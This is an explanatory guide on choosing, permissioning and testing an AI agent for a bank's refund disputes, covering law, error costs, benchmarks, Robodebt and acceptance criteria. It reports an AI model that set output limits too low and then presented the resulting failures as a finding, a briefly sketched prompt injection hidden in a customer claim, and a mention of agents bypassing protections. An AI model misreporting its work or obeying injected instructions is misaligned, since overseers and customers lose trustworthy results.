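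| Draft | Prepare a decision or message for a person to use, change or discard | Propose a refund and write a letter for the clerk to edit |
| Act after approval | Carry out a particular action once a person has approved it | Credit £180 when the clerk clicks "approve" |
| Act without approval | Carry out the action alone | Credit £180 and tell the customer |

When the agent only drafts a refund, the clerk has to enter it herself, so she at least sees the amount and the account. She can click a button without reading anything if the agent acts after her approval. Even read access carries some risk, as with the agent that mentioned a customer's pharmacy purchases in its letter.

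### What the law forbids or makes conditional

UK data protection law used to ban organisations from making important decisions entirely by software, with a few exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that rule, Article 22 of the UK GDPR, with a more permissive one, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, 2026). An organisation may now automate most such decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, get a human to intervene, and contest the result.

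These safeguards apply when a decision is both "significant", meaning that it has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, and "solely automated", meaning that no person was meaningfully involved. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives an automatic freeze on a bank account as an example of a decision that can be significant. A refused £180 refund is less clear, because the loss would only annoy some customers but would take a fortnight's food money from others. The ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can reliably identify the people whom a decision will seriously affect. The example bank can't identify those people from a card statement, so it should treat every refusal as significant.

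Two restrictions remain. A solely automated decision of this kind cannot rest even partly on sensitive data, such as health information, unless the customer explicitly consents or a narrow exception applies. If the disputes agent uses a customer's pharmacy purchases to decide that her claim is false, the refusal may be unlawful even if the claim was false. The organisation also cannot use a "recognised legitimate interest", a purpose that Parliament approved in advance, as the legal basis for such a decision. Preventing crime is one of these purposes, so a bank that wants an agent to close suspected fraudsters' accounts needs a different legal basis or a person involved in the decision.

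Under the draft guidance, a reviewer should understand the system's limits, consider the relevant facts and have authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because if the bank's staff review 5% of refusals, the other 95% are still solely automated.

The details may change because ministers can define meaningful involvement by regulation. The ICO was also collecting evidence for its planned statutory code until 20 November, as Rijo reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026).

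The EU kept the older approach, which would apply to the bank's customers in Dublin. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR allows a solely automated decision with serious effects only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score to accept or reject someone. A bank therefore probably cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm whatever the agent recommends.

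The EU AI Act bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, but the uses on its high-risk list are legal if the provider and deployer meet their duties. A system on the list can be exempt from most of those duties if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory job, such as sorting incoming documents, and does not profile people. The entry on creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so an agent that closes accounts over suspected fraud would probably not count as high-risk, even though it could do more harm than many systems that do. Leaders therefore can't assume that a task suits an agent just because it isn't on the list.

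Drug manufacturing may get a stricter rule. The 2025 draft of Annex 22, a planned addition to the EU's manufacturing standards for medicines, would bar language models from any application that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, although the European Medicines Agency had said it expected a final text by the end of the year. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency is reassessing the ban after respondents to the consultation supported allowing such models. Many of them wanted the rules to depend on what the system does and how critical that is, rather than on the technology, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations* (2026). Until the final text appears, a manufacturer would be unwise to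 build an agent that approves batches of a drug for sale.

### Five questions about an error

Most tasks pass the legal check, at least with conditions. The executive then needs to know how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, whether anyone can check what the correct answer was, how soon someone would notice an error, and how many cases the agent would handle before then.

Suppose the example bank is considering a second task for its agent, closing accounts that fraudsters seem to be using to move stolen money. The bank closes 200 such accounts a month. These are illustrative answers for the two tasks:

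| Question | Refund decisions | Account closures |
|---|---|---|
| How bad is an error? | About £150 | About £5,000, and sometimes much more |
| Can the bank undo it? | Usually, by correcting the payment | Only in part |
| Can anyone check the correct answer? | Usually, from device and delivery records | Often not with confidence |
| How soon would a fault show? | Within a week, from the weekly comparison | After about three months, from complaints |
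| How many cases come first? | About 2,300 | About 600 |

The usual way to compare the tasks is by expected loss, which is the number of cases multiplied by the error rate and the cost of an error. If the agent gets 1% of refund decisions wrong, it makes 100 errors a month at £150 each, an expected loss of £15,000. At the same error rate, it makes two wrongful closures a month at £5,000 each, an expected loss of £10,000. By this measure, closures look like the safer task to hand over.

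Closures look safer only because there are so few of them. The expected loss is £1.50 for each refund decision and £50 for each closure. The ranking also depends heavily on the bank's estimate that a wrongful closure costs £5,000. If the true cost is more than £7,500, closures have the larger total expected loss too.

It could easily cost more. A customer whose account closes without warning may not receive her wages or be able to pay her rent. If the bank also reports her to Cifas, a UK fraud-prevention body, a fraud marker can stay on file for six years and lead other banks to turn her away. The bank can pay compensation and remove the marker, but it can't restore a tenancy she has already lost. The bank could reasonably use a higher figure to account for this, but no payment would undo the harm, and the customer never agreed to exchange her home for a sum the bank chose.

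Wrongful account closures are also harder to find than wrongly refused refunds. If the agent refuses a valid refund, the customer knows what she bought and can dispute the decision. If the bank closes her account after reporting its suspicions to the authorities, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 can make it an offence to tell her about the report, so she may not know what mistake to correct.

The expected loss also assumes that the error rate stays at 1%. Suppose a faulty update raises it to 10% for both tasks. The bank notices the refund errors after a week, when the agent has decided about 2,333 cases and got 233 wrong, at a cost of £35,000. It notices the closure errors after three months and 600 cases. By then 60 people have wrongly lost their accounts, at a cost of £300,000 even on the bank's own estimate. Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*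 notes that the European Data Protection Supervisor has raised a similar concern about agents' errors cascading through many decisions before anyone spots them.

Some of the five answers should limit what the agent may do alone, whatever the other answers are. If the bank added all five into a single score, a small number of cases would offset irreversible harm. If an error would be serious and permanent, a person should make the decision. If nobody can tell whether the agent was right, it should only draft. Where errors are modest, visible and reversible, the agent can act alone, provided the bank can tolerate the damage a fault would do before anyone noticed.

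This puts account closures at the draft level. It also separates refunds from refusals, which the example bank had treated alike. The bank is less likely to notice a wrong refusal than a wrong refund, so the case for letting the agent refuse claims on its own is much weaker. The agent refuses about 2,000 claims a month. Two reviewers could spend about nine minutes on each of those, compared with less than two if they had to approve all 10,000 decisions. The bank would still have to measure how many errors they catch.

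### What agents do well

The research group Epoch AI tests models on work that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders mark the results by hand against a rubric of what Epoch would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In the October 2026 round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, and the two top-scoring models averaged 65% (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

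Epoch published results for six newer models in November. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of them met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models, however, matched an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at a first attempt, and they rated their own output above better work by people.

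An agent that scores 65% or 82% cannot necessarily take over that share of an organisation's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that an employee who submitted any of the October results would have had to revise it or start again. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for other models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models. A disputes agent could make the same kind of mistake by treating a timed-out search for device records as evidence against the customer.

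Epoch's tasks are few, come from one organisation and mostly involve open-ended research, so they are weak evidence about refunds. The October models did better on clearly defined work. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. Applying written refund rules to a payment record is probably closer to making a chart than to planning a research project. But Epoch can discard a bad chart before anyone sees it, which the bank cannot do with a refusal it has already sent.

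Tax advice is closer to the work of a regulated firm. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes a benchmark of 50 simulated tax assignments containing 1,789 files, many of them incomplete or contradictory. In one assignment, a client who had moved out of her flat in August 2024 asked whether she would pay less tax by selling it in October 2026 or in January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date met the residence condition for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. It did not mention that she would stop meeting the condition around the end of August 2027 and could lose the tax break if the sale was delayed past then.

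Surge AI sells training data and testing services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing where agents fall short. The example is still useful because a reviewer who checked only whether the agent's answer was true would have passed it. The bank's agent could fail in the same way if it correctly told a customer that she had authorised a payment, but did not mention that she could still claim for the missing parcel through the card network and that the time limit was approaching.

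### Why a benchmark average does not settle a task

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's index of general benchmarks, but they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. Their predecessors' relative performance also depended on the task. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 on the overall index but lower for software engineering.

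Average scores also don't show how often a whole piece of work is right. On a test of long office assignments by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5 met more of the individual criteria than any other model in June, but it met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. Test tasks also tend to come with the necessary material attached. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of office work and concluded that the tasks were too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over a whole job.

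Even an average from the bank's own cases can mislead. Suppose 9,000 of the month's claims are simple and the agent gets 99.5% of them right, while 1,000 involve theft and it gets 85% right. It makes 45 errors on the simple claims and 150 on the theft claims, so its overall accuracy is 98%. An executive who sees only that number would approve an agent that gets about one in seven theft claims wrong.

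A bank can use good benchmark results to decide which agents are worth testing, but it cannot work out from them how often an agent will wrongly refuse its customers under its own rules and with its own records.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI sets out how to limit what agents do. The Infocomm Media Development Authority launched it on 22 January 2026 and revised it on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

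Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assessing and limiting risks at the start, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and helping users to act responsibly. Risk assessment begins with the choice of task. An organisation considers what would make an error more harmful, such as sensitive data, the power to change records as well as read them, and irreversible actions. It also considers what would make an error more likely, such as a complex task, wide discretion or contact with outside material.

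Anyone with an account can send the disputes agent a claim, and a fraudster could include a sentence that looks like an instruction from the bank to approve the refund. Answering the five questions about errors would not reveal this risk, so the bank should add it to its assessment.

After choosing a task, the organisation gives the agent only the tools and data the task requires. Each agent has its own identity, so that staff can trace its actions to a responsible person. People approve actions at chosen points, especially before irreversible or high-stakes ones.

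The framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable. Two banks could follow it carefully and still disagree about whether an agent may refuse a £180 claim on its own. Executives at both banks could use the framework's considerations to explain their decisions, but they would still have to defend those decisions.

### Turning the choice into permissions

The bank should put the £500 refund limit in the payment system, which can reject a credit of £501 whatever the agent sends. Writing "never refund more than £500" in the agent's instructions is less reliable, because a language model does not always follow its instructions and a customer's message might contain conflicting ones. The ICO's concern about agents that bypassed protections is another reason to enforce limits in systems that the agent cannot change.

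For the disputes agent, the permissions might be:

- read the disputed payment, the device records and 90 days of card transactions, but nothing older;
- credit up to £500, and only to the account that made the payment;
- prepare a refusal, which the system holds until a reviewer approves it;
- send letters only to the address already on file, with no power to change that address;
- add a note recommending closure, with no access to the function that closes accounts.

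A limit on each case does not limit the total. If the agent pays 8,000 claims a month at an average of £150, the total is about £40,000 a day. A daily cap of £60,000 would interrupt a fraud ring that had found wording the agent always accepts. But a fault that made the agent pay every ordinary claim would not trigger the cap, because payments would rise to only about £50,000 a day. The bank would need to watch the refusal rate to notice this fault.

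The agent also needs its own login. If it uses a disputes clerk's account, it gets all her access, including any she kept from a previous job. The bank would then have an agent with permissions that nobody chose for it.

### How tasks grow unnoticed

Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant writing in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a drug company whose AI tool classified the risk of manufacturing problems. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of results by site, it noticed that the tool had never classified a problem at one site as high-risk.

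The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. It searched incident reports for words such as "sterile" and rated a problem low or medium risk when it did not find them. Some of those problems should have been rated high-risk. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

Nobody there seems to have decided to give the tool a harder task. The same thing could happen at the bank if a manager raised the refund limit to £1,000 during a busy month, or if the card business started accepting claims about cryptocurrency purchases. Each change would seem minor, but the agent would be deciding cases that the original approval didn't cover.

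An agent's authority can grow even when its permissions stay the same. A reviewer who has approved 500 correct refusals in a row may stop opening the files, and the agent then acts without any real approval. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* discusses the ICO's finding that some employers were making solely automated decisions about job applicants without realising it.

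The bank can guard against this by listing in advance the changes that require a new decision. The list should include a higher limit, a new type of claim, a new group of customers, an extra tool, a large rise in volume, and a sharp fall in the time reviewers spend on each case.

### What refusing costs

If the executive decides not to give the agent a task, people go on doing it, and they also make mistakes. In recent years, British tribunals have changed roughly two-thirds of the decisions they heard on the personal independence payment, a disability benefit that human officials assess. This shows that a human process can produce many wrong refusals, though two-thirds is not the officials' error rate, because most claimants never reach a hearing and those who do tend to have stronger cases.

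Suppose the bank handles 10,000 disputes a month, and its clerks get 3% of them wrong while the agent would get 1% wrong. Keeping the work with the clerks means 200 more errors a month, which cost £30,000 at £150 each. It could also cause delays. At ten minutes a dispute, the work takes about 1,667 hours a month, or 11 full-time clerks. If the bank has only nine, about 1,900 disputes a month join a queue, and the bank is likely to miss the next-day deadline for refunding unauthorised payments.

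Those figures would justify using the agent for refunds only if the 3% is accurate. Under the heading "No decrease", the draft of Annex 22 requires an AI system to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Bhandari points out that a company can apply that rule only if it has measured how well its people do the job. The bank could measure this by asking experienced staff to decide several hundred old disputes again without seeing the original outcomes. It should do this before launch, because afterwards there may be few clerks' decisions left to measure.

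Having people decide on account closures takes much less staff time. Reviewing 200 cases a month at half an hour each takes 100 hours, less than one person's full-time work. Delay matters because thieves can keep moving money through an account while it waits for review. But the agent can still assemble the evidence within minutes and put the most urgent cases first, so the bank keeps most of the speed while a person makes the decision.

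### What the written decision should contain

The executive should write down her decision before launch, while nobody knows how it will turn out. The law firm Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars* recommends that organisations identify every automated decision with significant effects and document how human review works. A record of the choice of task needs more than that. The bank's record for account closures might look like this (the details are illustrative):

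| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed task | Close accounts suspected of moving stolen money, about 200 a month |
| Decision | Refused; the agent may read records and draft a recommendation |
| Legal position | Significant decision; a person must review each case before closure |
| Main reason | A wrongful closure can do lasting harm that money does not repair |
| Other reasons | Correct answers are hard to check; a fault could run for three months |
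| Evidence considered | Trial on 150 past closures; staff disagreed with each other on 12 |
| Cost of refusing | About 100 staff hours a month, and some delay |
| Permissions | No access to the closure function |
| Objections | Head of fraud wanted automatic closure at night |
| Decided by | Chief operating officer, after advice from legal and risk staff |
| Next review | In six months, or after any change on the bank's list |

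An approval needs the same fields, plus the error limits the agent must meet. Objections are worth keeping even when they are rejected, because an investigator will want to know what the executive had heard and why she went ahead.

The reasons for a refusal also determine when the bank should reconsider it. If she refused because agents were not good enough, the decision may soon be out of date. The best success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a test of complete freelance projects, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, as Clark reports in *Import AI 464*. But if her reason was that a customer could lose their home and never learn why, a more capable model makes the error rarer without resolving the objection. The bank would have to change the process, for example by giving customers a quick way to reach someone who can reopen an account.

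## Writing acceptance criteria

Acceptance criteria are written, measurable conditions that the agent must meet before the bank uses it and for as long as it stays in use. An approval has to state the agent's error limits. "The agent must be correct" does not set a limit, because no test result could show that the agent had failed to meet it. Before writing the criteria, the bank has to define what counts as a correct decision.

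### Outcome, process and explanation

The outcome of a dispute is correct if the customer gets what the law and the bank's policy entitle her to. The process is correct if the agent used the right evidence in the right order and stayed within its permissions. The explanation is correct if the letter gives the real reasons for the decision and instructions for challenging it.

In the claim over £180 at the electronics shop, the agent should check the device records, find the new phone, refund the money and explain why. Small changes to the case produce different failures:

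| What happens | Outcome | Process | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds £180 without opening the device records and writes that it accepted her account | Right | Wrong | Right |
| The agent checks the records and refunds £180, but calls the refund a gesture of goodwill | Right | Right | Wrong |
| The agent finds only her usual phone and no sign of theft, refuses, and explains why; a thief had in fact hijacked the phone | Wrong | Right | Right |

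An agent that pays without opening the device records will look accurate while most claims are honest, but it will also pay fraudsters who write convincingly. The goodwill letter doesn't tell the customer that the law entitled her to the money, so she may give up if the bank refuses her next claim. The agent also writes the letter separately from making the decision, so the reasons in it may not be the ones that led to the refund, and somebody has to compare it with the records.

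The bank still owes £180 to the customer whose phone was hijacked, though a clerk with the same records would probably have refused her too. The bank should count the refusal as an error and then look for better evidence, because a better agent would not have helped.

A criterion for process should cover only the steps that matter, because one that fixed the whole sequence would fail many good decisions. The agent must open the device records before it proposes a refusal, and the payment system must confirm the credit before a letter promising money goes out. But the agent can read the customer's earlier disputes either before or after the delivery records.

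### Taking the rules from law and policy

For unauthorised payments, most of the rules come from the Payment Services Regulations 2017. The bank can turn them into conditions that somebody can check:

| What the Regulations provide | What the bank can check |
|---|---|
| A payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it, or to a series that includes it | The file holds evidence of consent to this payment, beyond a correct passcode |
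| If she denies authorising it, the bank must prove that it was authenticated, accurately recorded and unaffected by a technical fault | Every proposed refusal comes with these records |
| She must tell the bank without undue delay, and within 13 months of the debit | A person decides any refusal for lateness within the 13 months |
| The bank must restore her account to the state it would have been in | The refund covers any overdraft charges that the payment caused |

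A careless summary of a rule can change its meaning. Regulation 76 lifts the next-day deadline for refunds only if the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports them in writing to someone on a statutory list, such as a police officer. Staff might remember only that the bank can hold back a refund if it suspects fraud. An agent that follows the staff's version will delay refunds unlawfully, and it will pass any test based on that version.

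The refund amount needs the same care. Regulation 77 lets a bank make the customer bear up to £35 of the loss from a lost or stolen card, but generally only if she could have noticed that the card was missing before the payment. If a thief spends £90 in a shop, the correct refund may therefore be £90 or £55. The bank can waive the £35, because its policy may give customers more than the law requires, but never less. Each rule should cite its source so that a lawyer can tell which ones the bank is free to change.

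### When experts disagree

Phrases such as "reasonable grounds" and "undue delay" call for judgement, so the bank also needs decided examples. Two experienced members of the disputes staff could each decide the same 400 old claims, which is enough to find unclear rules but not to test the agent. Neither would see the original outcome or the other's answers. If they worked together, one would tend to defer to the other, and the bank would not learn where they disagree. The draft Annex 22 suggests a similar check for drug manufacturing, with several experts working independently.

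If the two agree on 360 of the 400 claims, their agreement rate is 90%. But if each refuses a fifth of claims, they would agree on 68% even if they chose which ones at random (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The 40 disagreements also give a minimum error rate for the experts. If every claim has one right answer, refund or refuse, one expert was wrong each time they disagreed. They made at least 40 mistakes in 800 decisions, an average of 5%, and more if they were ever both wrong on the same claim.

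The bank cannot apply a limit of 0.1% using answers this rough. If it marked a perfect agent against one expert who is wrong 5% of the time, the agent would appear to make 500 errors a month. The bank could not pick out ten real errors among that many false ones. It has to settle the disputed claims before it measures anything, though an agent could still be more than 90% accurate.

A senior adjudicator, who has not seen the agent's answers, decides each of the 40 claims and notes why the experts differed. The results might be:

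- In 14 claims, one expert missed a fact, such as a second phone on the account. The bank corrects the answer.
- In 20, the rule was unclear. For example, a mother gave her son her passcode for one game purchase and he made six more. The Regulations ask whether she consented to those payments, or to a series that included them. The bank writes a clearer rule, and the experts try it on new claims.
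- In 6, the evidence could not settle the matter, as when a relative may have pressured the customer. The agent must pass such claims to a person. At this rate there would be about 150 a month.

Later tests should still include the 40 claims that caused trouble. They are the hard ones, and an agent tested only on the other 360 would look better than it is.

### Sorting errors by severity

The bank needs to classify errors by severity. If it counts misspelt names and wrongly refused refunds in a single error rate, a thousand correctly spelt letters can make that rate look acceptable even when a customer has lost money. It should set the classes before anyone sees a test result and is tempted to downgrade a failure.

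An error is critical if it deprives a customer of money she is legally owed, leaves a vulnerable customer without human help, or takes the agent beyond its authority. The bank can usually correct a serious error, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a misleading letter, without lasting harm. But if a misleading letter leads a customer to give up a refund she is legally owed, the error is critical. Minor errors, such as clumsy wording, need to be counted and fixed, but the criteria set no limit on their number.

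The classes depend on harm to the customer, not cost to the bank. Paying a fraudster £150 costs the bank as much as wrongly refusing a customer £150 costs the customer, but the bank can absorb the loss more easily.

### The criteria for the disputes agent

The example bank's full criteria, with illustrative limits, are:

| Criterion | Limit | In a month of 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes to refuse a refund that the law requires | Below 0.1% of all decisions | Fewer than 10 customers |
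| The agent refunds the wrong amount, or refunds a claim when the bank owed nothing | Below 1% of refunds | Fewer than 80 customers |
| The agent skips required evidence, or its letter gives reasons that the records do not support | Below 1% of all decisions | Fewer than 100 customers |
| The agent fails to pass a case with signs of vulnerability to a person | None | 0 |
| The agent takes or attempts an action outside its permissions | None | 0 |
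| A listed customer group exceeds any of these limits | None | Depends on the group's size |

The bank counts the agent's proposed refusals before a reviewer sees them, because reviewers' corrections could otherwise hide the agent's mistakes. For the same reason, it counts an attempt to refund £501 even though the payment system blocks it.

The FCA treats customers as vulnerable if their circumstances make them especially likely to suffer harm, for example because of poor health, a recent life event or little money to fall back on. In a dispute, the signs might be a mention of a death in the family, confusion about a purchase or a remark about having no money for food. A note already on the account counts too. The experts should label these signs in the sample claims, because a criterion that covers "every case" is of little use unless they agree on which cases count.

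The limits also have to counterbalance each other. For example, an agent that refunded every claim would never wrongly refuse anyone, but it would fail the limit on amounts by paying about 2,000 claims a month that the bank did not owe. The agent could still meet all six criteria by passing every claim to a person, so the bank should set a minimum share of claims for it to complete, separately from the safety limits.

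Group limits catch harm that an average hides. Suppose customers over 70 make 1,000 of the month's 10,000 claims, and the agent wrongly refuses five of those and four of the other 9,000. Overall, it wrongly refuses 0.09% of claims, which is within the limit. But the rate for customers over 70 is 0.5%, about 11 times everyone else's. Draft Annex 22 would also allow different criteria for different subgroups. The bank may not know who has a disability, but it can compare wrongful refusal rates for customers who, for example, ask for large-print letters or have no smartphone.

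### What the executive is signing

The chief operating officer is more likely to grasp the 0.1% limit as a number of people. With 10,000 cases a month, it allows ten customers a month, or 120 a year, to be refused about £150 each that they are legally owed. A reviewer may catch some of these refusals, but the officer should not assume so until the bank has measured it.

The same ten customers are one in 1,000 of all claimants, but one in 200 of the 2,000 whom the agent would refuse. If the law entitles 1,000 claimants a month to a refund, they are one in 100 of those. A supplier will naturally quote the first figure, so the executive should see all three before she signs. She should also be reminded that the faulty update, at 30 wrongful refusals a day, would have used up the month's limit on its first day.

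### How strict the limit should be

One possible criterion is the human error rate. If clerks wrongly refuse 40 legally required refunds a month, an agent that wrongly refuses 39 leaves customers slightly better off. This is a sensible minimum, and the "no decrease" rule in the draft Annex 22 rests on the same idea. But if the clerks do the job badly, an agent that only matches them will also do it badly.

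The bank should also hold the agent to a stricter standard than the clerks, because a single fault in the agent can affect every claim of the same kind. The agent's limit of ten is therefore a quarter of the clerks' rate.

A limit of zero errors is right where the bank can enforce it cheaply. Software can block a forbidden payment, and passing a few hundred extra cases to people is a small burden compared with the harm of missing a customer in distress. Refund decisions involve judgement, so neither the agent nor a clerk could meet a limit of zero. The bank could prevent all wrongful refusals by refunding everyone, but about 2,000 undue refunds at £150 each would cost £300,000 a month, and more once fraudsters noticed. A limit that everyone knows is impossible also tempts staff to reclassify errors.

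However, the Regulations do not treat any number of wrongful refusals as acceptable. The 0.1% limit determines whether the bank may keep using the agent. The bank must still pay the nine customers wrongly refused within that limit, so it needs a way to find them.

The accountable executive should set the limit, within the risk the board has agreed to accept, because she will have to justify it. She should first consult engineers, who can estimate what is achievable; disputes staff, who know which errors hurt customers; and lawyers, who can identify the limits that the bank has no power to relax. The provider should not decide, since it profits from a launch. Under the draft of Annex 22, an expert in the work would be responsible for the criteria, and the company would have to approve them before testing began.

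### Robodebt

Robodebt, the Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts from average income, shows how a system can follow its specification and still break the law. According to the royal commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officials had long compared claimants' declared income with tax records. They reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. In 2015 the government adopted a plan to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years with minimal human involvement. It expected the wider budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

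If a person did not explain a discrepancy, the system averaged the income her employer had reported over a period, often a whole year. A hypothetical student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next 13, truthfully reporting no income. Her A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the system treats her as having earned that much while on benefits and raises a debt. She owes nothing, even though the arithmetic is correct, because the Social Security Act 1991 based entitlement on actual income in each fortnight.

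The software also had ordinary faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared or counted the same earnings twice. Fixing these faults would have made the system match its specification more closely, but it would not have made the system any more lawful.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set the policy, warned that averaging might not fit the legislation. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports no evidence that the Department of Human Services, which would run the scheme, received this advice at the time. But by February 2015, that department had told ministers in a briefing that the law would have to change. The proposal drafted for Cabinet a few weeks later said that no legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging.

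Scott Morrison, then social services minister, had signed the briefing and sponsored the proposal. The commission found that he should have asked why the legal position had reversed, and that by not asking he allowed Cabinet to be misled (quoted by Justice Beach, 2026, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). Morrison rejected the findings against him.

From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week. It had once reviewed that many files in a year. Its pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online system, had debts based on averages. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so people could not see what to challenge.

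Several checks then failed to stop the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined its business rules, the written specification for its decisions, and reported in April 2017 that they accurately reflected law and policy. Ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was legal, although the commission later found that deception involving the Department of Social Services had helped to obtain that report. Tribunal members set aside individual debts because an average could not prove what somebody had earned. The Department of Human Services dealt with those cases but kept the averaging rule. In August 2018 a law firm advised in draft that averaging was not permissible, but the Department of Social Services never had the advice finalised. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019.

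By then the scheme had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Beach. He also cited many documented deaths connected with the debts. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government repaid the money, settled a class action for A$112 million in 2021 and agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more in a settlement that Beach approved in June 2026. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

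Whether officials knew the scheme was unlawful remains legally unsettled. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia said that officials should have seen that averaging was unreliable, but found little evidence of actual knowledge. Documents the commission later made public supported claims that some officials had known or been recklessly indifferent. The 2026 settlement ended those claims without a trial.

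### Legal review of the criteria

A bank could repeat the mistake with one sentence in its policy, such as an instruction to refuse any claim where the correct passcode confirmed the payment. When engineers test the agent on old claims, it applies the policy every time, so its measured error rate is zero even though it refuses every customer whose passcode a thief had stolen. The engineers have no reason to object, because the agent does what the bank specified. A lawyer who compares the policy with the Regulations should find the fault quickly.

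The lawyer therefore needs to see the rules, their sources and the settled cases, not just the project team's summary. She should ask who, if the agent followed every rule perfectly, would lose money they are legally entitled to.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which a bank can adapt. It recommended that government proposals include any legal advice on whether the law must change and state whether the government's own solicitor has agreed with it. Departments should finalise draft advice within three months or record why they did not. Independent experts should be able to examine the business rules behind automated decisions. Officials designing a compliance programme should document which vulnerable people it may affect and consult groups that represent them. For the disputes agent, the bank could ask a debt-advice charity to read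 the criteria and attach the legal advice, including anything unfavourable, to the document the executive signs.

The bank should also repeat the review when outsiders disagree with its decisions. The Financial Ombudsman Service decides customers' complaints against UK financial firms. If it overturns a refusal, the bank should correct the payment and have a lawyer check the rule behind the refusal.

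A lawyer's approval can be worthless. In 2017 an in-house lawyer at the Department of Social Services advised that officials could use averaging "as a last resort", without citing any legislation or case that allowed it. The bank should require a legal source for every rule that limits a refund, and have a lawyer from outside the project check that the source supports the rule.

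## Testing the agent against the criteria and signing it off

Once a lawyer has checked the criteria, the bank has to test whether the agent meets them. The limit on wrongful refusals is the hardest to test because it allows fewer than one in every 1,000 decisions, and an agent that exceeds it could still get several hundred claims in a row right.

### How many claims the bank needs

Suppose the agent wrongly refuses exactly 0.1% of claims, so it only just fails. The chance that any one claim comes out clean is 0.999, and the chance that n claims all do is 0.999ⁿ. For 500 claims that is 61%, so a perfect score on 500 claims is weak evidence. By convention, testers accept a 5% risk of passing an agent that should fail. The bank therefore needs the smallest n for which

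0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Dividing the logarithm of 0.05 by the logarithm of 0.999 gives 2,994.2, so the agent must process 2,995 claims without a wrongful refusal. The rule of three is a statistical shortcut for this calculation. If n cases contain no errors, the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence.

A single error changes the result. If the bank tests 3,000 claims and finds one wrongful refusal, the observed rate is 0.03%, a third of the limit, and the project team will want to call it a pass. But an agent with a true rate of 0.16% would make no more than one such error in 3,000 claims about 5% of the time. The 95% upper limit is therefore about 0.16%, and the agent has not met the criterion. The bank would have needed a larger test:

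| Wrongful refusals found | Claims needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | About 4,740 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |
| 3 | About 7,750 |

The bank has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans to stop at 2,995 claims but carries on to 4,740 whenever it finds one error, an agent whose error rate is exactly at the limit has nearly an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%.

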